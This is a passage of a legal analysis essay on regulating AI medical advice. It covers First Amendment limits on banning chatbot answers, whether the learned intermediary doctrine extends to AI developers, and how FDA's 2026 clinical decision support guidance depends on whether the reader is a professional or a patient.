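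Gorsuch refused to let states silence whatever they consider "substandard care". He pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so on Colorado's theory a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, replied that a state cannot enforce any standard of care without taking a side on a medical question. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would be a harder case. At least three justices may therefore accept lighter review of some rules on what health professionals tell patients.

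The *Upsolve* ruling is open to challenge after *Chiles*, although New York's rules, unlike Colorado's, do not favour a viewpoint. The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal the day before it decided *Chiles* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026), but that was not a ruling on the merits. Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) promised to appeal Kaplan's dismissal. Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* (2026), a brief filed in June, cites *Chiles* against the dismissal and calls the Second Circuit's test "a distinction without a difference", because a state could describe any licensed subject as a purpose or a circumstance.

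### Three rules and one wrong answer

Suppose a state wants to prevent harm from answers like ChatGPT's false reassurance about Paxlovid and verapamil, and considers three rules.

If chatbot output counts as speech, a law that bans chatbots from giving medical answers singles out speech by subject, so the state would probably have to meet strict scrutiny. The state's best reply would follow *Upsolve*. If the ban covers only advice to individuals and leaves medical websites and books alone, intermediate scrutiny may be enough. The original version of New York's S7263 seems to fit that argument because it borrowed its definition of advice from the licensing laws.

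A licensing rule would restrict a chatbot more than a person, however. Kaplan upheld New York's rules partly because they set a condition that anyone willing to do the training could meet. A chatbot can't attend medical school or sit the licensing examination, so the same condition would bar it completely from giving the advice unless the state created a way for software to qualify. A ban is also harder to call narrowly tailored if licensing and malpractice law can prevent much of the harm without restricting the chatbot's answers.

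A narrower ban, on medical answers that depart from the standard of care, might do worse in court because the state would be choosing which medical opinions people may hear, which Gorsuch objected to. A ban on false answers alone would avoid some of that problem, but the Court has refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. Fraud is one of the few categories of speech that states have long been free to punish, so bans on posing as a licensed doctor, like the amended S7263, are easier to defend.

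The second rule requires a licence to act on a chatbot's answer for someone else. When the act is prescribing or dispensing Paxlovid, the rule regulates conduct, and the rule's validity does not depend on where the pharmacist got the information. The majority in *Chiles* stressed that Chiles prescribed no medication, and said that licensing has traditionally concerned qualifications, which this rule would test.

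The rule is weaker where acting for someone means talking to them. A neighbour who reads a chatbot's reply and tells a friend to pause her verapamil is in much the same position as Upsolve's volunteers. The Second Circuit would apply intermediate scrutiny, a test that a state's rule can fail. Its opinion mentions an August 2025 decision in which the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, found a licensing law unconstitutional even under that test. The Second Circuit's opinion also relies on *Hines v. Pardue*, in which the Fifth Circuit treated a Texas ban on veterinary advice by telephone or online as a regulation of speech. So a state can control who hands over the drug with little constitutional risk, but controlling who passes on the advice is riskier.

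Malpractice liability, the third rule, is the safest from First Amendment challenge where advice is given in words alone. Colorado compared its law to malpractice suits, but the majority rejected the comparison because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That requirement leaves room for speech, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor who had harmed nobody. A pharmacist who repeats ChatGPT's answer without checking the label would be liable only if the patient came to harm. Jackson's dissent cites an 1858 Texas case as an early example of liability for medical advice, so malpractice liability also has the kind of history the majority looks for. The majority did not say malpractice law is immune from challenge, though, and a suit over advice on a disputed medical question could still test it.

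### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The objection to the first rule depends on the First Amendment covering what a chatbot writes, and no appeals court has decided whether it does. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that it does because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails, and because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Bartholdi compares the developers' choices to those social media companies make when they arrange posts, which the Supreme Court treated as protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reaches a similar conclusion about many outputs, though not all.

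The opposing view is that speech needs a speaker who means something by it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that lawyers for the mother who sued Character Technologies over her son's death relied on a case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges remarked that a cat is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the trial judge took a related point from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, that AI output may not reflect any human's intent to express something. One can reply to the cat case that nobody designed Blackie to answer questions. Barrett's point is harder to answer, because a developer that chooses a model's general behaviour has usually never thought about the particular sentence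 a patient reads.

Focusing on the reader avoids part of this dispute. A patient has First Amendment rights even if ChatGPT has none, and a ban on medical answers takes information away from her. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge in the Character Technologies case accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. These positions are consistent, because a right to receive speech doesn't show that a given string of words is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, before any appeal on the question.

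If courts accept the listeners' argument, the First Amendment applies, but they must still decide which level of scrutiny to use and who wins. In *Upsolve*, 114 people signed a petition saying they wanted free legal advice from Udo-Okon, and nobody doubted that he and they were human, yet Kaplan dismissed the suit. Jackson would go further and limit patients' interest as listeners to treatments within the standard of care because, in her view, patients can't judge competing medical claims themselves. No other justice joined her, and she was writing about licensed professionals, whom patients have particular reason to trust.

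The argument from listeners' rights tends to favour reliance rules over bans, since a prescription requirement leaves a patient's right to receive information intact. Lawsuits would still be possible if AI output were protected. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons argues that what matters is a regulation's aim and its effect on speech. Access rules fall between reliance rules and bans. If a state, rather than a company, ordered a developer to withhold certain answers from people without credentials, those people could object as listeners, as they could under a ban.

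### Proportionality in Europe

European courts would put less weight on whether advice is speech or conduct. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so a patient could invoke it without proving that a chatbot is a speaker. States may restrict that freedom by law where necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including protecting health. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires any limit on a right to be necessary and proportionate.

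A court would therefore ask whether a ban on medical answers serves public health, whether a milder measure would do nearly as well, and whether the gain justifies what patients lose. A state could defend the ban without arguing that medical advice is conduct rather than speech, and because health is important, the court might give the state more latitude than it would get under strict scrutiny in the United States. But the state would need evidence that licensing, warnings and liability were not enough. A prescription requirement would be easier to justify, because it controls only the supply of the drug.

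## How does the learned intermediary doctrine work, and does it carry over to AI?

A prescription requirement controls the supply of a drug, and in the United States it also affects whom the drug's maker must warn. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker usually has to warn the prescriber, who then tells the patient what she needs to know. If the doctrine also covered AI, a developer whose system advises doctors would have to warn the doctors, not their patients.

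### The cases behind the doctrine

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), an Eighth Circuit case that the drug company lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a brand of chloroquine that doctors used to treat arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. Its maker, Sterling Drug, argued that it didn't have to warn about a side effect that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for products sold over the counter, because a warning on the packet doesn't help buyers who don't know they are sensitive. The Eighth Circuit rejected it for prescription drugs. The judges reasoned that the patient's doctor is a learned intermediary between her and the company, and that a doctor who knows the symptoms has a good chance of preventing the injury.

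In 1960 Sterling added the risk to a product card that its salesmen handed out, but the jury could conclude from the testimony that doctors seldom looked at those cards. Sterling sent a letter to every doctor in January 1963, too late for Cornish. The company also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court answered that if Sterling had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable whatever they did.

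The Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) set out the reasoning more fully and again went against the manufacturer. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine, which contained live, weakened virus. About two weeks later Anita had polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. The nurse had read the warning Wyeth enclosed with the vials, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents, and no doctor was present.

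The judges accepted that a drug maker normally only has to warn the prescribing doctor, because prescription drugs are complex and the doctor weighs their benefits and dangers for a patient he knows. But nobody had done that for Anita, and Wyeth had reason to know that public clinics gave the vaccine to anyone who came, often without time to assess each child. It therefore had to warn the parents or make sure the health department did. The court upheld a verdict of $200,000.

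Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) turned this reasoning into a general rule. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and many courts follow its summaries of the law. Under the rule, a drug's maker must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk by acting on them. It must warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position. The maker's duty therefore depends on whether providers can act on the warning, not only on whether the drug requires a prescription.

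### Four conditions, and the cases where they failed

One can draw four conditions from these decisions. Where they hold, it is reasonable to warn the intermediary instead of the patient.

- The intermediary knows more than the patient about the product.
- The intermediary can judge the warning, which means working out what it implies and acting on it.
- The intermediary knows the patient's individual case.
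- The intermediary controls access to the product, so the patient can't get it any other way.

Lawyers who defend drug companies put particular weight on the third reason. Bexis (2026), on a blog for such lawyers, collects rulings in which judges cited the personal relationship between doctor and patient as a reason for the rule.

The third condition was not met in the polio cases. *Reyes* followed *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1968 decision about a national vaccination programme. According to the LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense*, the jury found for Wyeth, but the appeals court reversed because the company had to warn the people who took the vaccine or arrange for someone else to warn them. The pharmacist who dispensed the vaccine in *Davis* was an expert, but didn't assess the people who took it.

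Oral contraceptives raise a different problem, because even a fully informed doctor may not be the person who makes the choice. Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho-Novum, and she had a stroke after about three years on the pill. The dispenser and a booklet warned of clots that could be fatal or damage the brain, but neither contained the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynaecologist but not MacDonald. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reinstated it in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985). The majority reasoned that healthy women needed their own written warning because they usually choose the pill themselves from several methods and see the prescriber about it once a year. A dissenting judge pointed out that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule to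 the pill, and that a doctor still has to decide whether it suits the patient.

Advertising can undermine the doctrine even when a doctor is closely involved. Norplant was a contraceptive that a clinician implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan* without mentioning the pain and scarring that removal could cause. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that promotes a drug directly to consumers should not escape all duty to warn them. The doctrine developed when drug companies communicated only with doctors, but by 1998 they were spending $1.3 billion a year on print and broadcast advertising to the public. Companies that advertise to patients can hardly argue that they have no way to warn them.

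West Virginia's highest court went furthest, declining to adopt the doctrine at all in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007). It did so partly because companies that could warn patients directly under the exceptions could also warn them in other cases. The state legislature adopted the doctrine by statute in 2016.

The legal scholar Timothy Hall argues that the doctrine effectively shields drug companies from the consequences of their own conduct, but acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to narrow it. Opponents of extending it to AI will probably do better by showing that one of its conditions fails on the facts, as in *Reyes*, than by arguing that the doctrine is out of date.

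### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient whose doctor received no adequate warning still has to prove that the omission caused her injury. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy 26 times after at least nine drugs had failed to relieve her severe depression. She says the therapy caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's maker, Somatics, did not tell her doctor about those risks. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, so the federal trial judge ruled for Somatics.

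In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a patient can prove causation even if a stronger warning would not have changed her doctor's decision to prescribe. She must show that her doctor would have passed the warning on, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's recommendation. Her own testimony that she would have refused isn't enough, because it comes with hindsight. The court rejected Himes's argument that Somatics, having failed to warn her doctor, then owed a warning to her.

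The justices did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read a better warning. Boranian, another defence lawyer, describes one of the first rulings on that question, *Canty v. DePuy Orthopaedics* (2024). The surgeon in that case could not recall relying on anything from the maker of a joint implant. A federal judge in California ruled for the company because a stronger warning could not have affected what the surgeon did or told his patient.

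That result is hard to reconcile with *Sterling*, where the company could not excuse itself by blaming doctors who hadn't kept up with the literature. The two cases are compatible if the method of warning matters, since an urgent letter might reach doctors who ignore a product card. But under *Canty*, a developer might escape liability because clinicians never open the documents that contain its warnings.

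### AI that advises the clinician

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish two pathways for AI advice on medicines. In the first, AI assists the clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records system, and the clinician decides what reaches the patient. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still protect developers from failure-to-warn claims in the first pathway, but not in the second, where there is no intermediary.

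Even on the first pathway, a court would usually have to extend the doctrine by analogy. The Restatement's rule covers products that a company may legally sell only on a provider's prescription. Some AI medical devices may qualify, but a general chatbot does not. A court could instead apply the ordinary rule described in *MacDonald*, a Massachusetts case, which lets a manufacturer rely on a middleman to pass on warnings only where that reliance is reasonable. The four conditions are a sensible test under either approach.

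| Condition | AI behind the clinician | AI advising the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary knows more than the patient | Yes, about medicine, though not necessarily about the AI system | No intermediary |
| Intermediary can judge the warning | Doubtful if the warning is only that the system makes mistakes | The patient has to judge it herself |
| Intermediary knows the individual case | Usually, if the clinician has time to consider it | The chatbot has only what the patient types |
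| Intermediary controls access | Yes, where the advice requires a prescription or an order | Not where the patient can act alone |

The second condition is the least well met when AI advises a clinician. Pfizer's label for Paxlovid gives prescribers instructions about verapamil. A developer's notice that its system may be wrong names no drug or dose, so a clinician can act on it only by checking every answer. In *Sterling*, a warning was useful because it listed the symptoms doctors should look for.

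Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, goes further and calls applying the doctrine to generative AI a categorical mismatch. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is well placed to evaluate what the manufacturer provides. Xu argues that when a language model backs up a false recommendation with fluent, invented evidence, a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect the problem.

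Xu illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function, with a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. A hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites guideline wording that doesn't exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets all three. The doctor, short of time, approves the higher dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

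The example doesn't fully support Xu's argument. The three criteria are on the label and the three numbers are in the patient's record, so a doctor who opened the label would find the error without knowing how the model works. The developer has never seen this patient and doesn't know that this answer is wrong, but it can measure how often the model invents guidelines and add an automatic check of doses against labels. The clinician is therefore better placed to catch a single error, but the developer can do more to reduce the number of errors. Xu's argument is stronger for advice that no one can quickly check, such as a risk score that a model computes from thousands of measurements.

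Time affects the third condition too. *Reyes* concerned a clinic where no one assessed the individual child, and AI could produce the same situation even in a clinic that has a doctor. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Automation* when that presumption fails. In their view, clinicians need the time, training, information and authority to challenge a model's output, but don't need to reconstruct its inner workings. They find the analogy with drugs strained where clinicians can't realistically verify what the system does, or where oversight depends on arrangements clinicians don't control.

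Another of Xu's hypothetical cases closely resembles the Texas clinic. A primary care practice uses a chatbot to rate patients' suicide risk. Staff have to review only the ratings above a set threshold, and over a year clinicians accepted 99% of the "low-risk" ratings. Clinicians officially supervise the system, but hardly anyone assesses the patients it rates as low-risk. By the logic of *Reyes*, a developer with reason to know this should not be able to rely on the clinicians to protect patients. The judges presumed that Wyeth, as an expert in its industry, knew how public clinics worked. A developer whose software records every approval may have much more direct evidence of how clinicians use it.

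In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) argues that FDA's oversight of AI devices may do little to prevent injuries, yet courts that defer to both the agency's process and the physician's expertise could deny compensation to patients whom neither protected. Courts don't have to defer to FDA in this way. In *MacDonald*, the majority treated compliance with FDA's labelling rules as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence, and let the jury decide whether the warning was good enough.

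### AI that advises the patient

Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of it. Their doctors may never find out. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

Without an intermediary, the developer would have a duty to warn the patient directly, as Wyeth did in *Reyes*. Courts would then have to decide what counts as an adequate warning. In *MacDonald*, the court let a jury find a warning about fatal clots inadequate because it lacked the word "stroke". By that standard, a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI makes mistakes looks very weak. But *MacDonald* was a minority position and concerned a drug with known side effects, whereas no developer can list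 in advance every error its model might make. A developer could still warn patients about the kinds of question its model handles badly, such as drug interactions.

*A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, considers whether AI itself might be the intermediary, so that a drug company could rely on it as it now relies on doctors. The doctrine assumes that doctors know more about medicines than their patients do, and the firm suggests the same reasoning might cover AI acting alone.

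That argument addresses only the first condition. A chatbot knows the patient's case only as she describes it, and it usually doesn't control access to anything. In at least one exception, a pilot in Utah lets the AI platform Doctronic renew certain prescriptions from a set list, which gives it some control over supply. Even there, the comparison with a doctor is incomplete, because a patient can sue a doctor who fails to pass on a warning. If a drug company could meet its duty by warning a chatbot, and the chatbot left out the warning, the patient would have no one to sue unless the chatbot's developer took on the doctor's duty.

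### What the doctrine leaves standing

Those who would apply the doctrine to AI can reply that it limits only the duty to warn. In *Himes*, the California justices stressed that the doctrine gives manufacturers no general immunity. The Restatement lists defective manufacture and defective design separately from inadequate warnings. A doctor who falls below the standard of care also remains liable for malpractice. A patient injured by the apixaban recommendation could therefore sue the doctor for failing to check the label, or the developer for releasing a system that didn't check it.

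The value of the claim against the developer depends on which test for defective design a court uses. Under section 6(c) of the Restatement, a prescription product is defective in design only if reasonable providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. An AI system that helped even one class of patients would probably pass. The test for ordinary products, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, is easier for plaintiffs to meet. It also suits general-purpose AI better, because providers don't prescribe chatbots. A plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and US states differ on that question. In 2025, a federal court in Florida accepted a version of that argument about a chatbot. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI.

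Suppose, though, that a doctor knows the system can be wrong, checks its answer as carefully as her colleagues would, and still approves a convincing fabrication. She probably isn't negligent, and the developer has warned her. If the court also rejects the design claim, the patient gets nothing. Drugs also injure people without anyone being at fault, but those patients have usually heard about the risk and accepted it, while a patient is much less likely to have heard that software suggested her dose.

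Xu proposes sharing the loss in such cases. The less meaningful human review a system gets, the more liability its developer would bear, with strict liability for systems that in practice advise patients without review. Where a clinician must approve the output, the developer would pay part of the damages if the answer was false and potentially harmful, its support was fabricated, and the clinician could not feasibly have verified it. Xu says the scheme still needs testing. Most disputes would probably be about whether the clinician could feasibly have verified the answer, and in the apixaban case the developer would argue that the clinician could have checked the label.

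## How does US medical software law depend on who the user is?

Under US medical software law, a clinician's ability to check a program's answers also helps determine whether the program counts as a medical device, and so whether its developer must satisfy FDA before selling it.

Federal law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. A product, including software, is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker has to show FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a process called 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices usually need full approval based on clinical evidence.

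In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act amended section 520 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to exclude some software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exclusion most relevant to AI advice, section 520(o)(1)(E), covers some clinical decision support software, meaning software that gives recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.

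### Two tests of the data and two of the reader

A software function falls under the exclusion only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as published studies and clinical guidelines.
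3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, because the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about an individual patient.

FDA reads criteria 1 and 2 as limits on the data that go into the software. Criteria 3 and 4 concern who uses the output, and neither mentions accuracy. Software that gives correct recommendations fails criterion 3 if its developer intends it for patients, while software that is sometimes wrong can meet both criteria if its users are professionals who can see the basis for each recommendation.

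FDA defines professionals broadly. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of FDA's current interpretation, includes anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Pharmacists, nurses, clinical social workers and technologists all qualify, even if they do not specialise in the question at hand. The pharmacist who wanted to know whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil would count. FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lets a professional enter several drug names and see their known interactions. The same program would be a device if the developer offered it to patients, although FDA might choose not to regulate it.

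The exclusion is an unusual reliance rule because it places no duty on the pharmacist and doesn't restrict who may read the recommendations. It encourages developers to address their recommendations to trained people and explain them, because doing both avoids FDA review. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a function to device regulation, after public notice and comment, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

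### What FDA changed in January 2026

The four criteria leave a lot to interpretation, so developers look to FDA's nonbinding guidance, which describes the agency's thinking. FDA issued one version in 2022 and a more permissive one on 6 January 2026.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In both versions, a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails criterion 3 because FDA doesn't regard it as a mere recommendation. In 2022, FDA said that software was a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that FDA deleted both statements. FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, where only one option is clinically appropriate and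 the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

Enforcement discretion protects a developer less than an exemption does. The function still fails criterion 3, so it is still legally a device. FDA can also withdraw its discretion later, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out. It made the January changes without seeking public comment, so it could presumably reverse them just as quickly.

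FDA loosened two other criteria. Under criterion 2, the 2022 version limited patient information to the kind clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. FDA now accepts other information if well-understood sources support its relevance. Under criterion 4, developers may now describe their methods more generally and should avoid overloading the reader.

FDA kept the rule that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The bias can lead a professional to follow bad advice or to miss something because the system didn't prompt her, and FDA considers it stronger when a decision is urgent. FDA still treats software that advises patients or caregivers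 as a device.

FDA replaced the 6 January text on 29 January with a version that, according to its history note, makes a minor correction by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages. Time-critical software still fails criterion 4 in the current version.

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that FDA kept many of its policies and did not fundamentally deregulate the field, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger worry more, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software. These assessments are compatible because the rules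 about who the reader must be have hardly changed, but a doctor can now get a single diagnosis or a risk score from software that FDA has never reviewed.

### One heart risk score in four versions

One of FDA's examples shows how the criteria work together. A program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. FDA varies the program's time frame and its data. The last row of the table varies the reader, based on FDA's general rule on patients, because FDA does not vary the reader for this program.

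| Version | Who sees it | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Doctor | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | It gives a single output, but the doctor has time to review it |
| Risk in the next 24 hours | Doctor | A device that FDA oversees | The doctor is unlikely to have time to review it |
| Future risk, using genetic variants of no established relevance | Doctor | A device that FDA oversees | The input lacks accepted support |
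| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Patient | A device, and other FDA policies determine whether the agency enforces the rules | The reader is not a health professional |

Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA has not said where the line falls between "future" and "24 hours." Its other examples narrow the range a little. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant gets enforcement discretion, while software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements does not. But a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings is also a device, and FDA gives no time frame for it. A developer whose score covers the next 30 days would have to guess which side of the line it falls on or ask FDA.

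The genetic version fails because of the data it uses, probably partly because a doctor can't check how the program interprets them. FDA lets software use an established genetic finding from the medical record, such as a patient's BRCA1 status, to suggest more frequent mammograms. A doctor knows what a BRCA1 mutation means for breast cancer, but she can't judge whether a program gives the right weight to a variant whose effect on the heart hasn't been established, even if the developer tells her exactly what the program did.

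The fourth version contains the same calculation and the same number as the first, and is a device only because the patient reads it. This seems odd given the dangers, since a patient who learns that her long-term risk is high usually has weeks to see a doctor, whereas a doctor who gets a wrong 24-hour prediction may act on it within minutes. The statute's user test can't reflect that difference because it only separates health professionals from everyone else. FDA compensates by choosing not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk patient software, but it has less reason to hold back with higher-risk software. In another FDA example, a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient is a device both because its user is not a professional and because the decision is time-critical.

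### What the professional must be able to see

To meet criterion 4, a developer has to give the professional enough information to judge a recommendation for herself. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover four matters, though a developer may reach the same result in another way:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be
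- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any data that are missing or look wrong

Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the software discloses, but only one is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and rank treatments for a doctor who has time to think. The exempt program ranks chemotherapy drugs. It gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, identifies the studies that best match the patient and adds the warnings from the drugs' labels. The program that is a device ranks treatments for depression, but it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or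 show the warnings.

Software can fail criterion 4 for poor disclosure even if its training set is large. FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor can't tell which information it used from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors led to its suggestion.

These requirements are harder for a large language model to meet than for a program that searches a fixed set of studies. FDA doesn't rule the technology out, since it accepts AI as a method that a developer may summarise. But a citation helps only if the source exists, and ChatGPT invented references when pharmacists tested it in 2023. A model that retrieved the Paxlovid label and showed the entry for verapamil would do much better. FDA advises that software for drug interactions link directly to a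 trusted, up-to-date source, such as the US government's DailyMed collection of drug labels.

### Being able to check and actually checking

Criterion 4 depends on what the developer intends professionals to be able to do, not on what they actually do. Suppose two hospitals use the chemotherapy program, and doctors at one open the studies before choosing a drug while doctors at the other accept the first drug on the list within seconds. The program is exempt at both hospitals, even though the second hospital's doctors rely primarily on its recommendations, which Congress wanted exempt software to avoid.

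Exemption also makes FDA less likely to learn of harm. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but developers of exempt software do not have to.

Clinicians also have doubts about how much they can check. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument concerned regulated devices, but it applies at least as strongly to exempt software, which no regulator has evaluated.

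Defenders of the criterion can reply that a developer has to know before selling a product whether it needs FDA's permission, and could not plan if the answer depended on each hospital's habits. FDA also regulates products, while the states regulate doctors, and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation without checking it may be liable for malpractice. The rule on time-critical software already takes some account of behaviour, because it is based on the assumption that people in a hurry won't check.

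That reply justifies fixing a product's status before sale, but it doesn't show that the test is strict enough. FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets criterion 4. Such testing can show that a doctor understands the explanation when asked to read it. It is less likely to show whether she will read it at the end of a long clinic, when even a decision that isn't urgent for the patient has to fit into a ten-minute appointment. Criterion 4 doesn't require developers to measure how often professionals catch errors in practice.

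### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

The other main objection is that the companies whose software reaches the most patients can avoid these rules by disclaiming any medical purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026 that let consumers connect their medical records to a chatbot, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI said its product, ChatGPT Health, was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If FDA accepts that statement, ChatGPT Health is not a device, and FDA never has to apply the four criteria. A small company that openly sells patients an app for managing heart disease can't avoid the rules this way.

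In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer should not decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, how it is distributed and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile treat the company's failure to prevent people from seeking diagnoses as a deliberate design choice, and so as evidence of intent.

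The law firm Mintz (2023) described the main legal obstacle to FDA regulating chatbots. Under FDA's rule on intended use, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unapproved medical purpose is generally not enough by itself to show that the company intends that use. On that reading, FDA could regulate a chatbot only if the company promoted or encouraged the medical use.

Mintz was writing almost three years before ChatGPT Health, and a company that invites people to upload their medical records does more than know what they ask. That invitation seems better evidence of a medical purpose than a lack of safeguards, since search engines also let people look up their symptoms. If missing safeguards made a chatbot a device, as Martin and Peile argue, a developer could avoid FDA review by making the chatbot refuse to discuss symptoms. A statute about who may rely on software would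 then in effect restrict what chatbots say, and patients would lose the answers.

Makary took the opposite view of information for consumers. According to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he said in January 2026 that companies whose device or software was "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation unless they claimed it was medical grade. He added that he didn't want people changing their medicines because of a screening tool. The survey that Etkin and Joralemon cite found that many people already change their medicines because of a chatbot.

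FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products on the same day as its guidance on decision support. A wearable may now estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes without FDA review, as long as its maker makes no medical claims. It may suggest that the user see a professional, but it can't tell her that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, who won't know why they should seek advice.

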